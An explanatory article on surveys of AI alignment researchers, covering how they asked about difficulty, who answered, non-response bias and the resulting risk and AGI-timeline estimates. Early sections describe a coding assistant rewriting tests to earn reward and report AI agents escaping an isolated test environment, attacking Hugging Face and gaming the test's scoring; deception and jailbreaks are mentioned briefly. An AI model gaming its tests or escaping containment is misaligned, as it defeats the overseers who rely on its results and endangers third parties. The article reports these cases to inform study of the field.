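# Surveys of AI alignment researchers: how hard they think the problem is and which research they think promising

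## What do these surveys ask, and why were they made?

Surveys of AI alignment researchers ask people who work on AI safety how hard they think the problem is and which research they think deserves support. A handful have appeared since 2020, including questionnaires, polls and interview series. Most are small and informal, and the organisers usually belong to the field and published their results on a blog or forum.

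Alignment means getting AI systems to pursue what their developers or users intend, including when the systems are more capable than the people overseeing them. People use the word to cover different things, as reflected in the title of the 2026 paper *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*. Alignment researchers do technical research on alignment, and there are few of them. According to *A layman friendly summary of alignment research*, about 1,250 people worked as AI safety researchers worldwide in 2025, while the companies building the most advanced systems employed more than 17,000.

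The difficulty starts with training. Engineers have no formula for "write good software", so they reward something they can measure and hope that it tracks what they want. Suppose a company trains a programming assistant by rewarding it whenever its code passes a set of tests. The assistant can earn the reward by writing correct code or by rewriting the tests until anything passes. If rewriting the tests is easier, training will reinforce it. The system then does what it was rewarded for, and the company gets broken software. Scott Alexander's blog post *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* gives human examples of the same gap. Votes, profits and reported crimes are easy to count, while the quality of a candidate or the value a company provides is not. These measures work tolerably well in ordinary life, but alignment researchers worry that they would fail once very capable systems pursued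 them.

In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI broke out of an isolated environment during a test of their cybersecurity skills and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and Redwood Research, two safety organisations that investigated at OpenAI's invitation, found that about 700 agents took part, mainly to learn how the test's scoring worked and get round it, according to the Czech news report *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*.

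How hard it will be to close this gap in far more capable systems is an open question. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) finds little scientific consensus on it, and quotes the AI company Anthropic, for which the task "could lie anywhere on the spectrum from very easy to impossible". The same paper suggests what would count as evidence. If developers keep struggling with reward-hacking (the trick with the tests), with deception and with jailbreaks that talk a model out of its rules, the problem looks harder; if they find remedies that go on working as models grow, it looks easier. Until that evidence settles the matter, people fall back on expert judgement, and eight efforts to collect it supply most of what follows:

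- In August 2020 Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021), asked safety and governance researchers which paths to an existential catastrophe they found most likely, meaning human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects.
- In May 2021 Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) put two questions about the probability of a ruined future to people working on long-term AI risk, and published the answers as *Existential risk from AI survey results*.
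- In 2022 members of the alignment team at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, marked how far they agreed with each item on a list by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist, of reasons why artificial general intelligence (AGI, AI that can do most human work) will end in disaster; the result is *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments*.
- In early 2024 AE Studio, a company with alignment projects of its own, ran the questionnaire behind *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, which covered the state of the field, research directions and the respondents' personalities.
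- Between March 2023 and February 2024 Euan McLean held the long interviews that he summarised in *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024).
- In the winter of 2024–25 O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), had specialists score technical research areas one by one.
- In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a gathering of leading figures in the field, asked attendees about the risk of extinction or disempowerment, the date of AGI and the best use of more resources.
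- In mid-2026 Compassion Aligned Machine Learning (CaML), a group that wants AI systems to show compassion for all sentient beings, ran agree-or-disagree polls; it reported the June round in *What is the alignment community thinking* and opened another in July with *Community polls on alignment controversies II*.

### Three ways to ask how hard it is

The organisers have asked in three different ways how hard alignment is, and the same person can give answers that seem to clash.

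Bensinger asked for the probability that the future will turn out drastically worse than it might have, first "as a result of humanity not doing enough technical AI safety research", then as a result of AI systems not doing what the people deploying them wanted. To clarify the first question, he described a comparison world in which ten thousand top researchers, well managed, work on safety for 200 subjective years before AGI arrives. The answer to that question therefore measures how much danger respondents think such an effort would remove. They may give a low probability because they think the problem is easy or because they think no amount of research would help. Bensinger anticipated this, and added the second question partly for that reason.

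Respondents' notes give other reasons why the two numbers can differ. One person answered 26% on missing research and 66% on AI systems that do not do what their deployers intended, explaining that builders might ignore a good solution or implement it badly, that safety might always reduce performance and so lose out to competition, or that a solution might not exist. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett asked a broader question still, about catastrophes "due to AI" that included wars and deliberate misuse, which could happen with perfectly aligned systems.

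Another way is to ask whether the field is on track. AE Studio asked researchers to rate the claim that current alignment research is on track to solve alignment before AGI arrives, using a five-point Likert scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The answer depends on how soon a researcher expects AGI as well as how fast they think the research is moving, so two researchers who agree about the pace can answer differently if one expects AGI in four years and the other in forty. AE Studio also asked them to rate the claim that current research covers the space of plausible approaches well.

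Members of the DeepMind team rated each claim in Yudkowsky's list on a scale from agree to disagree and added comments. One claim, for example, is that developers will at some point face a "first critical try" with a dangerously capable system and must get alignment right on that attempt. Members often accepted an argument as stated but rejected what it was supposed to imply about risk. Two of them mostly agreed, for instance, that some problems will first appear only in dangerous settings, but added that researchers can still study those problems, or analogous ones, in safe settings beforehand. The team concluded that it should have collected two scores, one for the truth of the statement and one for its implications for risk.

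A hypothetical respondent shows how the answers can fit together. She thinks alignment is solvable and that thirty years of well-funded work would produce reliable methods. But she expects AGI in ten years and sees a 60% chance that the methods will not be ready, so she disagrees that the field is on track. In three out of four of those cases, she expects early failures to be mild enough to learn from or to frighten governments into a halt. Her probability of catastrophe is therefore a quarter of 60%, or 15%. She accepts several of Yudkowsky's arguments but finds few of them fatal. A colleague who believes that no method exists might put catastrophe at 50%, but would have to answer Bensinger's question about missing research with a number near zero, well below hers, because more research would not help.

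Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, gave a real example of such a mixture in September 2026. He called the risk from present models low but put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%, according to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*. He also said that Anthropic was "not clearly on track" to solve alignment for superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, according to Eastern Eye's *Why are companies unable to do anything*. Each of these statements, quoted alone in a headline, could give a different impression of his views.

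### The research that respondents rated

Several organisers also asked which research agendas deserve support. An agenda is a line of work with its own methods and account of how it would reduce risk. AE Studio took its list from a public catalogue, *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment & safety*. O'Brien and colleagues divided the field much more finely, into 105 areas under 20 headings, after consulting about fifteen experts. Most agendas fall into six broad families.

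Evaluations are tests of what a model can do or tends to do, based on its behaviour. A tester might check whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon, or whether it deceives the people it works for. The weakness of these tests is that a model capable of deceiving its testers might pass them.

Mechanistic interpretability, the best-known branch of interpretability research, tries to work out how a neural network produces its outputs by studying its internal parts. This might expose a plan that the network's good behaviour conceals. Yudkowsky replies that knowing a system plans to kill us does not tell us how to build a more powerful one that doesn't.

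A third family of approaches changes the model through training. Developers train it further on chosen examples, edit it directly, or try to train deception out of it, hoping the goals they instil will hold in situations the training didn't cover.

Scalable oversight deals with supervising models whose work is too advanced for the people or weaker models judging it. In iterated distillation and amplification, for example, a person does a hard task with help from several copies of a model, developers train a new model to imitate what they produce together, and the process repeats with the new, better model.

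Some researchers would have AI do alignment research, an approach AE Studio categorizes as "make the AI solve it". *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) reports a modest version of this, in which AI systems worked on ten alignment failures that public benchmarks or automated audits can already measure. The paper warns that the results may not carry over to open-ended research that people find hard to supervise, where the field most needs help.

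Finally, theoretical researchers look for guarantees, either designs that can be proved safe or a sound account of corrigibility, a system's property of letting people correct it or switch it off.

A high rating for a research family means different things in different surveys. AE Studio used a scale from "very unpromising" to "very promising" and let respondents decide what "promising" meant. O'Brien and colleagues measured importance and tractability separately. Respondents rated importance by how strongly they agreed that solving an area's core challenges would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, defined as more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. They rated tractability by how strongly they agreed that about $10 million extra over two years would bring significant, measurable advances. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that these definitions favour work with quick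 results. Their threshold for severe harm is far below extinction.

The lists are also biased towards ideas that have been written up, since respondents can't rate an idea that isn't listed. Arb Research, which produced the 2025 edition of the *Shallow review*, says its review mostly captures "legible work on legible problems", the kind that already yields papers. AE Studio cautions that its ratings reflect what current researchers favour within one catalogue's categories, and that nobody should abandon theory because of them. McLean avoided the problem by asking an open question about which research direction or other activity would reduce existential risk the most, how it would do so, and whether it could backfire.

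### Why people run them

The most practical reason for these surveys is to guide funding and career choices. O'Brien and colleagues point out that earlier overviews of the field described research directions without ranking them. They argue that funders, policymakers and newcomers may then favour the most visible laboratories and the prevailing style of work, crowding out less publicised research that would do more good.

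Surveys can also test claims about what "experts think". In 2017 Bensinger predicted that at least 80% of the safety researchers at five leading organisations would give more than a 10% chance to a permanent and drastic loss of the future's value because of unsolved technical problems. He repeated the prediction in a forum argument in 2021, then checked it with a survey, and the answers fell well short of it. The podcast host Robert Wiblin made a similar claim in 2026, when he introduced an interview by saying that most people in AI safety expect AI systems to acquire goals disastrously at odds with humanity's unless somebody makes an enormous effort to prevent it. His guest, Rohin Shah, who heads AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, disagreed. He thought the arguments make that outcome plausible enough to justify a good deal of work, but that none of them shows it happens by default.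 Clarke, Carlier and Schuett had come close to testing Wiblin's claim when they asked for the probability of catastrophe if one community stopped contributing to AI safety and governance. But their question was about catastrophe, and a respondent could expect AI systems to acquire badly misaligned goals and still expect people to contain the damage.

The word "researchers" also causes confusion, because it can mean AI researchers in general or people who work on AI safety, and neither group can represent the other. Semafor's *Researchers think there's a 5% chance AI could wipe out humanity* reported on a survey of more than 2,700 AI researchers in general, most of whom do not work on alignment. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, also surveyed AI experts generally, and notes that many of them are sceptical of alignment research. People in the safety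 field know its arguments better, but they joined because they already found the danger credible, as Alexander observes of the Clarke survey.

McLean began his interviews because many alignment researchers' opinions "exist only in people's heads and in lunchtime conversations", and he wanted to know which views were consensus, which were contested and which were fringe. The DeepMind team wanted to find out which arguments worried its own members and what that meant for their work. AE Studio said in its call for responses, *Survey for alignment researchers!*, that it wanted a better model of the field. Its questionnaire asked respondents for their own views and then for their guesses at the community's, so that the company could see how accurately researchers judge one another's views.

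AE Studio and CaML also had a stake in the answers. AE Studio works on what it calls neglected approaches, and it interpreted its results as support for more of them. CaML said the polls would help ground its research agenda.

The last motive is to find where experts disagree. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett write that by 2020 critics had attacked the original stories of AI catastrophe and proposed several new ones, mostly in blog posts, and nobody could say which of them experts found plausible. CaML also hoped that mapping agreement and disagreement would show where research should go next. A poll can mislead here because people may disagree only about what a word means. When CaML asked whether the AI safety community neglects non-human suffering, opinion split widely, partly because respondents judged neglect by different standards. Those who agreed tended to measure it against the moral stakes,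 while those who disagreed measured it against common-sense opinion. One reader told CaML that his answers to some questions could range from strongly disagree to strongly agree depending on the definitions, and he suggested wording the questions as strictly as a forecasting site would. He conceded that this would mean fewer answers, and CaML replied that extra precision may make the polls less accessible.

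## Who was asked, and who answered?

Nobody keeps a register of alignment researchers, so each organiser had to decide whom to invite and how. The list or channel an organiser uses is called the sampling frame, and people outside it cannot answer. Clarke, Bensinger, O'Brien and their co-organisers worked from lists and published how many people they had invited, so readers can calculate the response rate, the share of those invited who answered. For the other surveys, nobody outside the organising team can say how many people saw the invitation and did not answer.

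Two of the organisers recruited through LessWrong and the EA Forum, discussion sites where much writing on alignment first appears. EA stands for effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good.

| Survey | When | How the organisers reached people | Invited | Answered | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* | August 2020 | Messages to researchers at leading safety and governance organisations, and to some independents | 135 | 75 | 56% |
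| Bensinger, *Existential risk from AI survey results* | 3–26 May 2021 | Two groups directly, five organisations through a representative | about 117 | 44 | about 38% |
| *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* | August 2022 | Colleagues on one team | not published | 8 | unknown |
| McLean, *Big Picture AI Safety* | March 2023 – February 2024 | Individually chosen interviewees | not published | 17 | unknown |
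| AE Studio | early 2024 | Posts on LessWrong and the EA Forum, with $40 to charity per eligible respondent | open to all | about 125 | none possible |
| O'Brien and colleagues (IAPS) | 21 December 2024 – 4 March 2025 | Authors of key publications, then experts in thinly covered areas | 515 | 53 | 10.3% (printed as 10.6%) |
| Summit on Existential Security | February 2026 | People attending the event | not published | 59 who agreed to publication | unknown |
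| CaML, panel | mid-2026 | Individually chosen researchers | not published | 14 | unknown |
| CaML, open polls | mid-2026 | Polls on the EA Forum, advertised on LessWrong and a popular blog | open to all | 1,444 votes over 15 polls | none possible |

### Lists of invited researchers

Clarke, Carlier and Schuett got the highest response rate, with 75 answers from 135 people. They wrote to researchers at organisations they considered leading, including MIRI, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford, the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley and the funder Open Philanthropy. They do not list OpenAI or DeepMind, and some of the organisations they do list, such as the Center for Security and Emerging Technology in Washington, work mainly on policy. *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* is an abbreviated write-up that does not break down responses by employer, so readers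 cannot tell whether the 60 people who did not reply came mostly from one kind of organisation.

Bensinger first planned to survey only technical safety researchers at five organisations. Rohin Shah persuaded him to add Open Philanthropy and people who work on strategy and forecasting. He wrote directly to MIRI's research team and to people who had recently left OpenAI. He asked a representative at each of OpenAI, DeepMind, FHI, CHAI and Open Philanthropy to pass the survey to everyone "who researches long-term AI topics" or had done a lot of such work in the past.

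Representatives know better than outsiders who does the work at their organizations, but they differ on whom to count. FHI's representative sent the survey to a fairly large group and thought that five to eight of them might not count. CHAI's representative gave a headcount from memory. At OpenAI, Beth Barnes posted the survey in a chat channel of 85 people, told them to reply only if they fitted the description, and guessed how many did. Bensinger therefore calls his total of 117 "quite approximate". If it were off by twenty, the response rate could be as low as 32% or as high as 45%. At least two of the answers came from FHI's general staff.

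Because MIRI's staff had a reputation for pessimism, Bensinger checked whether his colleagues were more likely to respond than others. They made up 17 of the 117 people invited (15%) and 5 of the 27 respondents who named an employer (19%), about one more person than their share of the invitations would predict. The check is incomplete because the other 17 respondents named no employer. MIRI staff made up 11% of all 44 respondents if none of those 17 worked there, and 39% if the twelve other MIRI staff invited were all among them. No respondent named DeepMind as their employer.

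He also compared response rates by when people received the survey. Among those who named an employer, about 30% of the people reached in the first two days answered, compared with about 28% of those reached two weeks later, so lack of time was probably not the main reason people didn't answer. The comparison cannot show whether those who didn't answer held different opinions. *Existential risk from AI survey results* also notes that the answers may be distorted because respondents knew the organiser rated the risk as high, and some had been following the forum argument that prompted the survey.

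Clarke's and Bensinger's surveys both went to people at MIRI, FHI, CHAI and Open Philanthropy, nine months apart, so many of the same people probably received both. Where their results agree, the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from two separate groups.

O'Brien and colleagues cited a few example papers for each of their 105 research areas. They invited each paper's first author, some co-authors, and other people they found through specialists' recommendations or a literature search. They wrote to 470 people four days before Christmas 2024 and sent three reminders in January. In February, after checking which categories had few answers, they wrote to 45 more experts. They received 53 responses, fewer than they had hoped for, and suggest paying respondents next time.

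This sampling frame reached people whom a forum post would probably miss. Of the 43 respondents who answered the optional questions about themselves, roughly half were academics. But many of those invited had written the papers used as examples of the research areas, and the instructions encouraged them to rate the areas they knew best. If researchers tend to overrate their own work, the ratings will be too high for the areas respondents work in. O'Brien and colleagues could not test this because the responses were anonymous. They also could not rule out that invited experts had forwarded the survey to others, in which case the true response rate would be even lower than 10.3%.

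The 53 respondents produced 546 assessments, only about five per area. O'Brien and colleagues dropped 29 areas that had two or fewer ratings for importance or for tractability. That removed everything under fairness, accountability, ethics, privacy and the safety of systems other than language models. The area ranked first in the final list had a perfect score for importance, based on three people's ratings.

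### What the missing answers could change

Non-response bias is the error that arises when the people who answer a survey differ in their views from those who do not. Suppose that 22 of Bensinger's 44 respondents hold some view. Another 73 people received the survey and did not reply. If none of them holds the view, the share among all 117 recipients is 19% (22 of 117). If all of them hold it, the share is 81% (95 of 117). Based on the survey alone, the true share could be anywhere between these two figures.

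If a fraction *r* of the people invited respond and a fraction *p* of those respondents hold a view, the share of everyone invited who hold it lies between *rp* and *rp* + (1 − *r*). The width of that interval is 1 − *r*, whatever the respondents said. For Clarke's survey it is 44 percentage points, so if half the respondents hold a view, anywhere from 28% to 72% of those invited could hold it. For the IAPS survey the width is 90 points, and the same range would be 5% to 95%.

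The extremes of the 19% to 81% range are unlikely, since they require all 73 people who didn't respond to think alike. A conventional margin of error instead assumes that the respondents are a random draw from the list. Under that assumption, an even split among Bensinger's 44 respondents would put the share among all 117 people between about 38% and 62%. This range is narrower only because of what it assumes about the people who didn't respond.

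If 50% of the respondents held the view but only 30% of those who did not answer did, the true share among everyone asked would be about 38%. The survey would be off by about 12 points, which is the proportion who did not answer (62%) multiplied by the 20-point gap between the two groups. A gap of that size would not be surprising, because some people join the field out of fear and others because they find the problems interesting.

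Medians, which several of the organisers report, are even more sensitive to non-response. If all 117 of Bensinger's invitees were ranked by their answers, the median would be the 59th. Since 73 of them did not answer, the 59th could be a non-respondent, so the survey sets no limit on the median. Clarke's survey does set limits, though wide ones. The middle person out of 135 is the 68th, and if all 60 non-respondents had given lower answers than everybody else, the 68th would be the eighth-lowest respondent. The same reasoning applies if they had all given higher answers, so the median for everyone invited must lie between the eighth-lowest and the eighth-highest answer.

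Surveys of the field are biased because people join it when they already find the danger credible. McLean acknowledges this bias in *Big Picture AI Safety*, and even a 100% response rate would not remove it. A commenter on *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk*, a 2023 forum post, compared quoting surveys of long-term AI researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind without a caveat to citing the views of specialists in one branch from a survey of philosophers. For example, most specialists in the philosophy of religion believe in God, but that is weak evidence that God exists.

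### Open invitations

AE Studio recruited nearly all of its respondents by posting a link on LessWrong and the EA Forum. An open post can reach independent researchers and people at small organisations whom no list would include, but it reaches only people who read those sites and choose to fill in a questionnaire.

AE Studio surveyed about 125 people and offered to give $40 to charity for each respondent who was an alignment researcher with current grant funding. Its donation tally covers 93 people, so roughly a quarter of the sample either did not qualify or did not choose a charity. AE Studio's post names about two dozen organisations with at least one respondent, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to small research groups. Most respondents were under 30, men outnumbered women by almost nine to one, and 18% said they led or helped to lead an alignment organisation.

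One reader disputed that the respondents were the people most would think of as "alignment researchers" or "organisation leaders". The reader had started the questionnaire, found it long and full of uninteresting compulsory questions, and given up. The reader argued that a survey run by a little-known, for-profit newcomer would put off many researchers, so the sample would lean towards people who valued their time less. The reader expected these people to be more junior, often without a full-time post, and the leaders among them to run small or informal groups.

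AE Studio replied that it had reached the population it meant to reach, since about 80% of the alignment sample was receiving funding for the work and about 75% had been doing it for more than a year. It added that the survey took around 15 minutes, so the $40 donation per respondent was equivalent to about $160 an hour. It also said that the reader's expectations while filling in the form were poor evidence about who eventually completed it.

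AE Studio's own figures show that only about 40% of the sample had been involved in the field for two years or more, so most respondents were recent arrivals, even though most had funding. AE Studio also found that stricter inclusion rules did not change its main results to a statistically significant degree. This answers the worry that junior respondents skewed the results, but it does not account for senior researchers who closed the form halfway through, because they left no data to filter.

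Another comment gives the sex ratio at MATS, a training programme that pairs newcomers to the field with experienced mentors. MATS reported four men to every woman among its scholars that winter and twelve to one among its mentors. AE Studio's ratio of almost nine to one lies between them, which fits a mix of beginners and established researchers better than a sample made up almost entirely of beginners. But sex is only a rough guide to seniority, and MATS's intake may not be typical.

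Any EA Forum user could vote in CaML's open polls, and nobody checked whether voters did alignment research. The polls drew 1,444 votes, about 96 each, though at least one, on whether work to prevent astronomical suffering is on track, had only 73 respondents. CaML advertised the polls on LessWrong and in an open thread on Scott Alexander's blog, and takes the spread of answers to some questions as a sign that people with varied interests took part. It suggests using a separate form next time, since people had to go to the EA Forum to vote. A poll about AI and animals may attract people who already care about animals, and CaML has no way to measure how many. Its community results are best read as the views of interested forum users, some of whom are researchers.

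### Summit attendees and hand-picked groups

The Centre for Effective Altruism runs the Summit on Existential Security. The organisers surveyed people who were about to attend and published the answers of the 59 who consented. The results therefore depend on both whom the hosts invited and which respondents were willing to release their answers.

When the results appeared on the EA Forum, a commenter objected that the invitations favoured one intellectual circle, centred on effective altruism and two shared offices, Constellation in Berkeley and Trajan House in Oxford. The commenter guessed that this circle accounts for about 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety. The organisers had also included memos by prominent members of the circle on the reading list. These memos argued for more work on AI-enabled takeovers by humans, and the organisers then asked attendees whether that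 problem deserved more resources. The commenter thought that presenting the result as what "leaders and key thinkers" believe would amplify voices that were already prominent.

The organiser who replied agreed that the group was selected, and thought this fair for an event about existential risk, but doubted that the memos had mattered much. The platform soon began to rank memos by attendees' votes, and many attendees had probably finished the survey before reading any, though the organiser did not have full data. The survey was prompted partly by existing disagreement over how the field spends its resources, and the organiser concluded from it that leaders hold a wide range of views.

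A different critic cared less about which circle people came from than about how senior they were. At a gathering of that size, the critic argued, only a few people from each school of thought really lead it, so the average blends their answers with those of people of much less influence. The critic named five schools that the Berkeley and Oxford circle does not describe well:

- researchers around MIRI;
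- the Pause AI movement, which campaigns to halt development;
- academic machine learning;
- people who study the social and multi-agent side of safety;
- Anthropic.

This critic thought a better test of diversity would be whether the organisers had invited the sharpest opponents of the majority view from each school. An attendee estimated that about two and a half of the five schools were decently represented.

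How much the objection about seniority matters depends on what the survey is for. A survey meant to predict where the field's money will go should give more weight to those who control it, but one meant to find out what most researchers think should count everybody equally, and the Summit is the wrong place to run it. Commenters had a similar argument about *Big Picture AI Safety*. One complained that McLean's 17 interviewees over-represented the leading AI companies, Open Philanthropy and the groups it funds, and technical researchers, all of whom, the commenter said, tend to be more optimistic than people at organisations like MIRI. Another replied that "representative sample" could mean at least three things: an equal chance for everyone who has done any work on AI safety, a sample weighted by influence, or a sample weighted by how far one respects each person's judgement. The second commenter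 suggested that the first was really objecting to the omission of a school of thought they found promising.

McLean did not claim that his sample was representative. He picked people for diversity of opinion and background, for seniority, and for being easy to track down. He approached several MIRI staff, but none was available. He especially regretted their absence because many interviewees criticised MIRI and he could not include its side. Three of his interviewees worked at Google DeepMind and two at FAR AI, the non-profit that funded the project. The rest came from fields as varied as law and protest organising. He names every participant, so readers can judge the mix themselves, which they cannot do with Bensinger's redacted spreadsheet.

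CaML also names the 14 members of its panel, which allowed Howie Lempel to criticize its makeup in a comment on the results. He counted about five who seemed to work mainly on animal welfare or the sentience of digital minds, one who worked on astronomical suffering, and at least one more who was unusually focused on suffering, which is about half the panel. CaML had noted at the end of its post that the panel was "likely more interested" in such questions than the wider community. Lempel thought this far too mild, since hardly anyone would say that close to half of the core researchers in alignment work on those subjects. CaML conceded the point and offered to state it at the top, but defended choosing people who had thought deeply about the topic. The objection matters most for the panel's answers about animals and suffering, and less for technical questions such as whether deceptive AI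 systems can hide from interpretability tools.

The DeepMind poll is the narrowest, covering eight people from one team. A team member put the company's two alignment teams at about 20 to 25 full-time staff at the time, so the eight may have been around a third of them. They worked together and had discussed the arguments beforehand, so their answers are less independent than those of eight strangers. The organiser hoped other groups would run the same poll. In a later note on *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments*, she wrote that none seemed to have done so, though some had asked for the template, and that she had not repeated it with her own team.

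### How much of the field the samples cover

The share of alignment researchers these numbers represent depends on the size of the field. The best current estimate comes from *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), which counts organisations and their staff. It puts the field at about 600 full-time equivalents (two half-time people count as one) in technical AI safety and 500 in non-technical work such as governance. The same author's estimate for 2022 was 300 and 100. The 1,250 in *A layman friendly summary of alignment research* is closer to the combined total of 1,100 than to the 600 in technical work.

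*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* relies on guesses about what fraction of each organisation's staff worked on safety, and acknowledges that some of them were too high. Readers thought the total was more likely too low. Such a count easily misses people who do relevant research outside safety organisations, especially at universities. One reader said the figure for CHAI was far too low and put the real number at about 18 technical staff. Another noticed that revisions always went upwards. The author's estimate for 2016, for example, rose from fewer than 50 technical researchers to more than 100. It seems safer to treat the figure of 600 as a minimum.

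If all of AE Studio's 125 respondents had worked full time on technical research, they would have made up between a fifth and two fifths of the field in early 2024. The real share was smaller because the sample included many part-timers and beginners. The Summit's 59 respondents are about 5% of the 1,100. O'Brien and colleagues invited 515 people, which is close to the estimated number of technical staff in the entire field, so the two sources must define the field very differently. Many of those invited were presumably machine learning academics who have written on robustness or security and would not appear in a count of staff at safety organisations.

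The older surveys are also dated because the field has grown. If technical staff doubled between 2022 and 2025, at least half of the jobs that existed in 2025 did not exist when Clarke and Bensinger sent out their surveys. Research fellowships may change the mix further. By one count, they will turn out 2,000 to 2,500 fellows in 2026, several times the estimated technical workforce. If someone posted AE Studio's questionnaire again today, more trainees than employed researchers could easily respond unless the form screened trainees out.

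Even the largest samples include few people from some groups. Academics made up about half of the IAPS respondents who described themselves, but in the other surveys they come mainly from a few institutes close to the safety community, such as CHAI and FHI. McLean interviewed two professors. The organisers' main write-ups don't break respondents down by country. Most of the organisations they name are American or British, with a few exceptions such as MILA and Dalhousie University in Canada. None of the named organisations is Chinese, although Chinese companies build some of the most capable open models.

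The surveys also cover the companies unevenly. Google DeepMind has one of the larger alignment groups, but no one in Bensinger's survey named it as an employer, and it is not on AE Studio's list. Some respondents may still have worked there, since both surveys let them leave the question blank. Its staff's views are known mainly from the poll of eight and McLean's three interviews. Anthropic was founded in 2021, too late for Clarke's survey. McLean interviewed one of its researchers, Evan Hubinger, and AE Studio's list includes the company, but this shows only that at least one respondent worked there.

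## How likely do they think failure is?

The most recent estimates come from the Summit on Existential Security in February 2026. Its organisers asked attendees: "What is the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100?" Disempowerment roughly means that humans lose control of their own future, though respondents understood the word in several ways. Among the 59 people who let the organisers publish their answers, the median answer was 25% and the mean was 34%.

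The answers ranged from 5% to 95%, and the middle half fell between 14% and 50%. The most common answers were between 20% and 29%, with a second cluster at 50% and above. Nine of the 59 respondents gave 70% or more.

The nine most worried respondents account for most of the difference between the mean and the median. The median is the 30th of the 59 answers in order of size, so it stays the same whether the highest answer is 60% or 95%. The mean depends on the size of every answer, and answers can be much further above 25% than below it. If those nine respondents had each answered 25%, the median would not have changed, but the mean would have dropped from 34% to about 27% or lower.

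The median better describes a typical respondent. The mean suits a reader who thinks every respondent is equally likely to be right and wants a single probability that reflects all their answers. Journalists sometimes confuse the two. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked machine learning researchers a similar question in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, and IFLScience reported the median answer, 5%, as the mean. The mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

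The Summit question doesn't mention AI or specify any other cause. One respondent thought complete extinction would be hard to bring about, and put most of their probability on indirect effects of technology, such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. Most of the others presumably had AI in mind, given who attended, but the total includes some risk from other sources.

### When they expect AGI

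The organisers also asked for the year by which respondents saw a 50% chance of AGI. They defined AGI as a system, or collection of systems, able to fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy, whether or not employers adopt it. The median answer was 2033 and the mean was 2034. Half the answers fell between 2031 and 2036, and the full range was 2027 to 2045. Several people said they would have given an earlier date if the definition had left out manual work, and one put the difference at one to three years.

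Respondents who expected AGI sooner had a weak tendency to give higher risk estimates. The correlation between the expected year and the risk estimate was −0.25, where 0 means no relationship and −1 means one falls in perfect step as the other rises. Squaring the correlation shows that about 6% of the variation in risk estimates is associated with the expected year. If the 59 respondents were a random sample of a larger group, the correlation in that group could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.48 to zero.

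The relationship may look weak partly because the respondents barely disagree about when AGI will arrive. None gave a date later than 2045, so the survey provides little evidence about how someone who expects AGI in 2070 would rate the risk. Probably few such people were at the Summit. One commenter on the results noted that people who think AGI is very far away have less reason to make a career in AI safety, so they seldom become leaders in it.

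Respondents' middle guesses for the date lie close together, but each respondent could still be very unsure. A single forecast can cover a wide range of dates. Early in 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gave superintelligence a 10% chance of arriving by 2027 and a 10% chance of arriving after 2195.

### Bensinger's two questions

In 2021, Rob Bensinger asked how likely it was, with no time limit, that the future would be "drastically less" valuable than it could have been. The median answer was 20% for this happening because of too little technical safety research, and 30% for it happening because AI systems did not do what their deployers wanted. The means were about 30% and 40%.

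In his notes to the questions, Bensinger defined technical safety research as good-quality work on getting highly capable systems to produce reliably beneficial long-term outcomes. He wanted respondents to compare against an imaginary world in which ten thousand researchers make a huge effort, not one in which God hands over a perfect program.

Of the 19 respondents who named one of the five organisations in Bensinger's 2017 prediction as their employer and did technical or strategic research, 11 (58%) answered the first question with more than 10%. He had predicted 80% or more. Among the 15 technical researchers, 10 (67%) gave such an answer. Bensinger thought the field had probably changed since 2017, but also that he should have hedged the claim when he repeated it. With 19 people, two or three different answers would have moved the result by more than ten points.

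The gap between a person's two answers shows how much of the danger they think research could remove. Call the futures that the huge research effort would have rescued *R*, and the futures spoiled by AI systems that don't do what their deployers wanted *M*. The first answer is the probability of *R* and the second is the probability of *M*. Many ruined futures belong to both sets, and these cancel out in the subtraction:

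P(*M*) − P(*R*) = P(*M* but not *R*) − P(*R* but not *M*)

The first term on the right is the chance that AI systems go wrong in a way that even a vast research effort would not have prevented. The second is the chance that AI systems do what their deployers wanted and the future is still ruined, in a way that research would have prevented.

For most people who explained a gap between their two answers, the gap came mainly from AI failures that technical research alone would not stop. One respondent answered 20% and 90%, and so put at least 70% probability on such failures. They commented that enough technical research is "necessary but not sufficient", because humanity needs a major effort on a much wider range of things. Another answered 20% and 50%, explaining that work on deployment seemed very important but did not count as technical research. A third, who answered 10% and 12%, expected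 that some people building AI would ignore the research findings.

One respondent did the opposite, answering 10% and 5%. They reasoned that a massive research effort might also fix coordination failures between people, such as nuclear war, and so save some futures in which AI systems never went wrong.

Answers to the first question alone are a poor guide to how dangerous people think AI is. Three of the respondents whose comments Bensinger published gave a 20% chance of disaster from neglected safety research, but their answers to the second question were 20%, 50% and 90%. Reporting only their first answers would hide that one of them thinks the future will very probably go wrong and another thinks it very probably won't.

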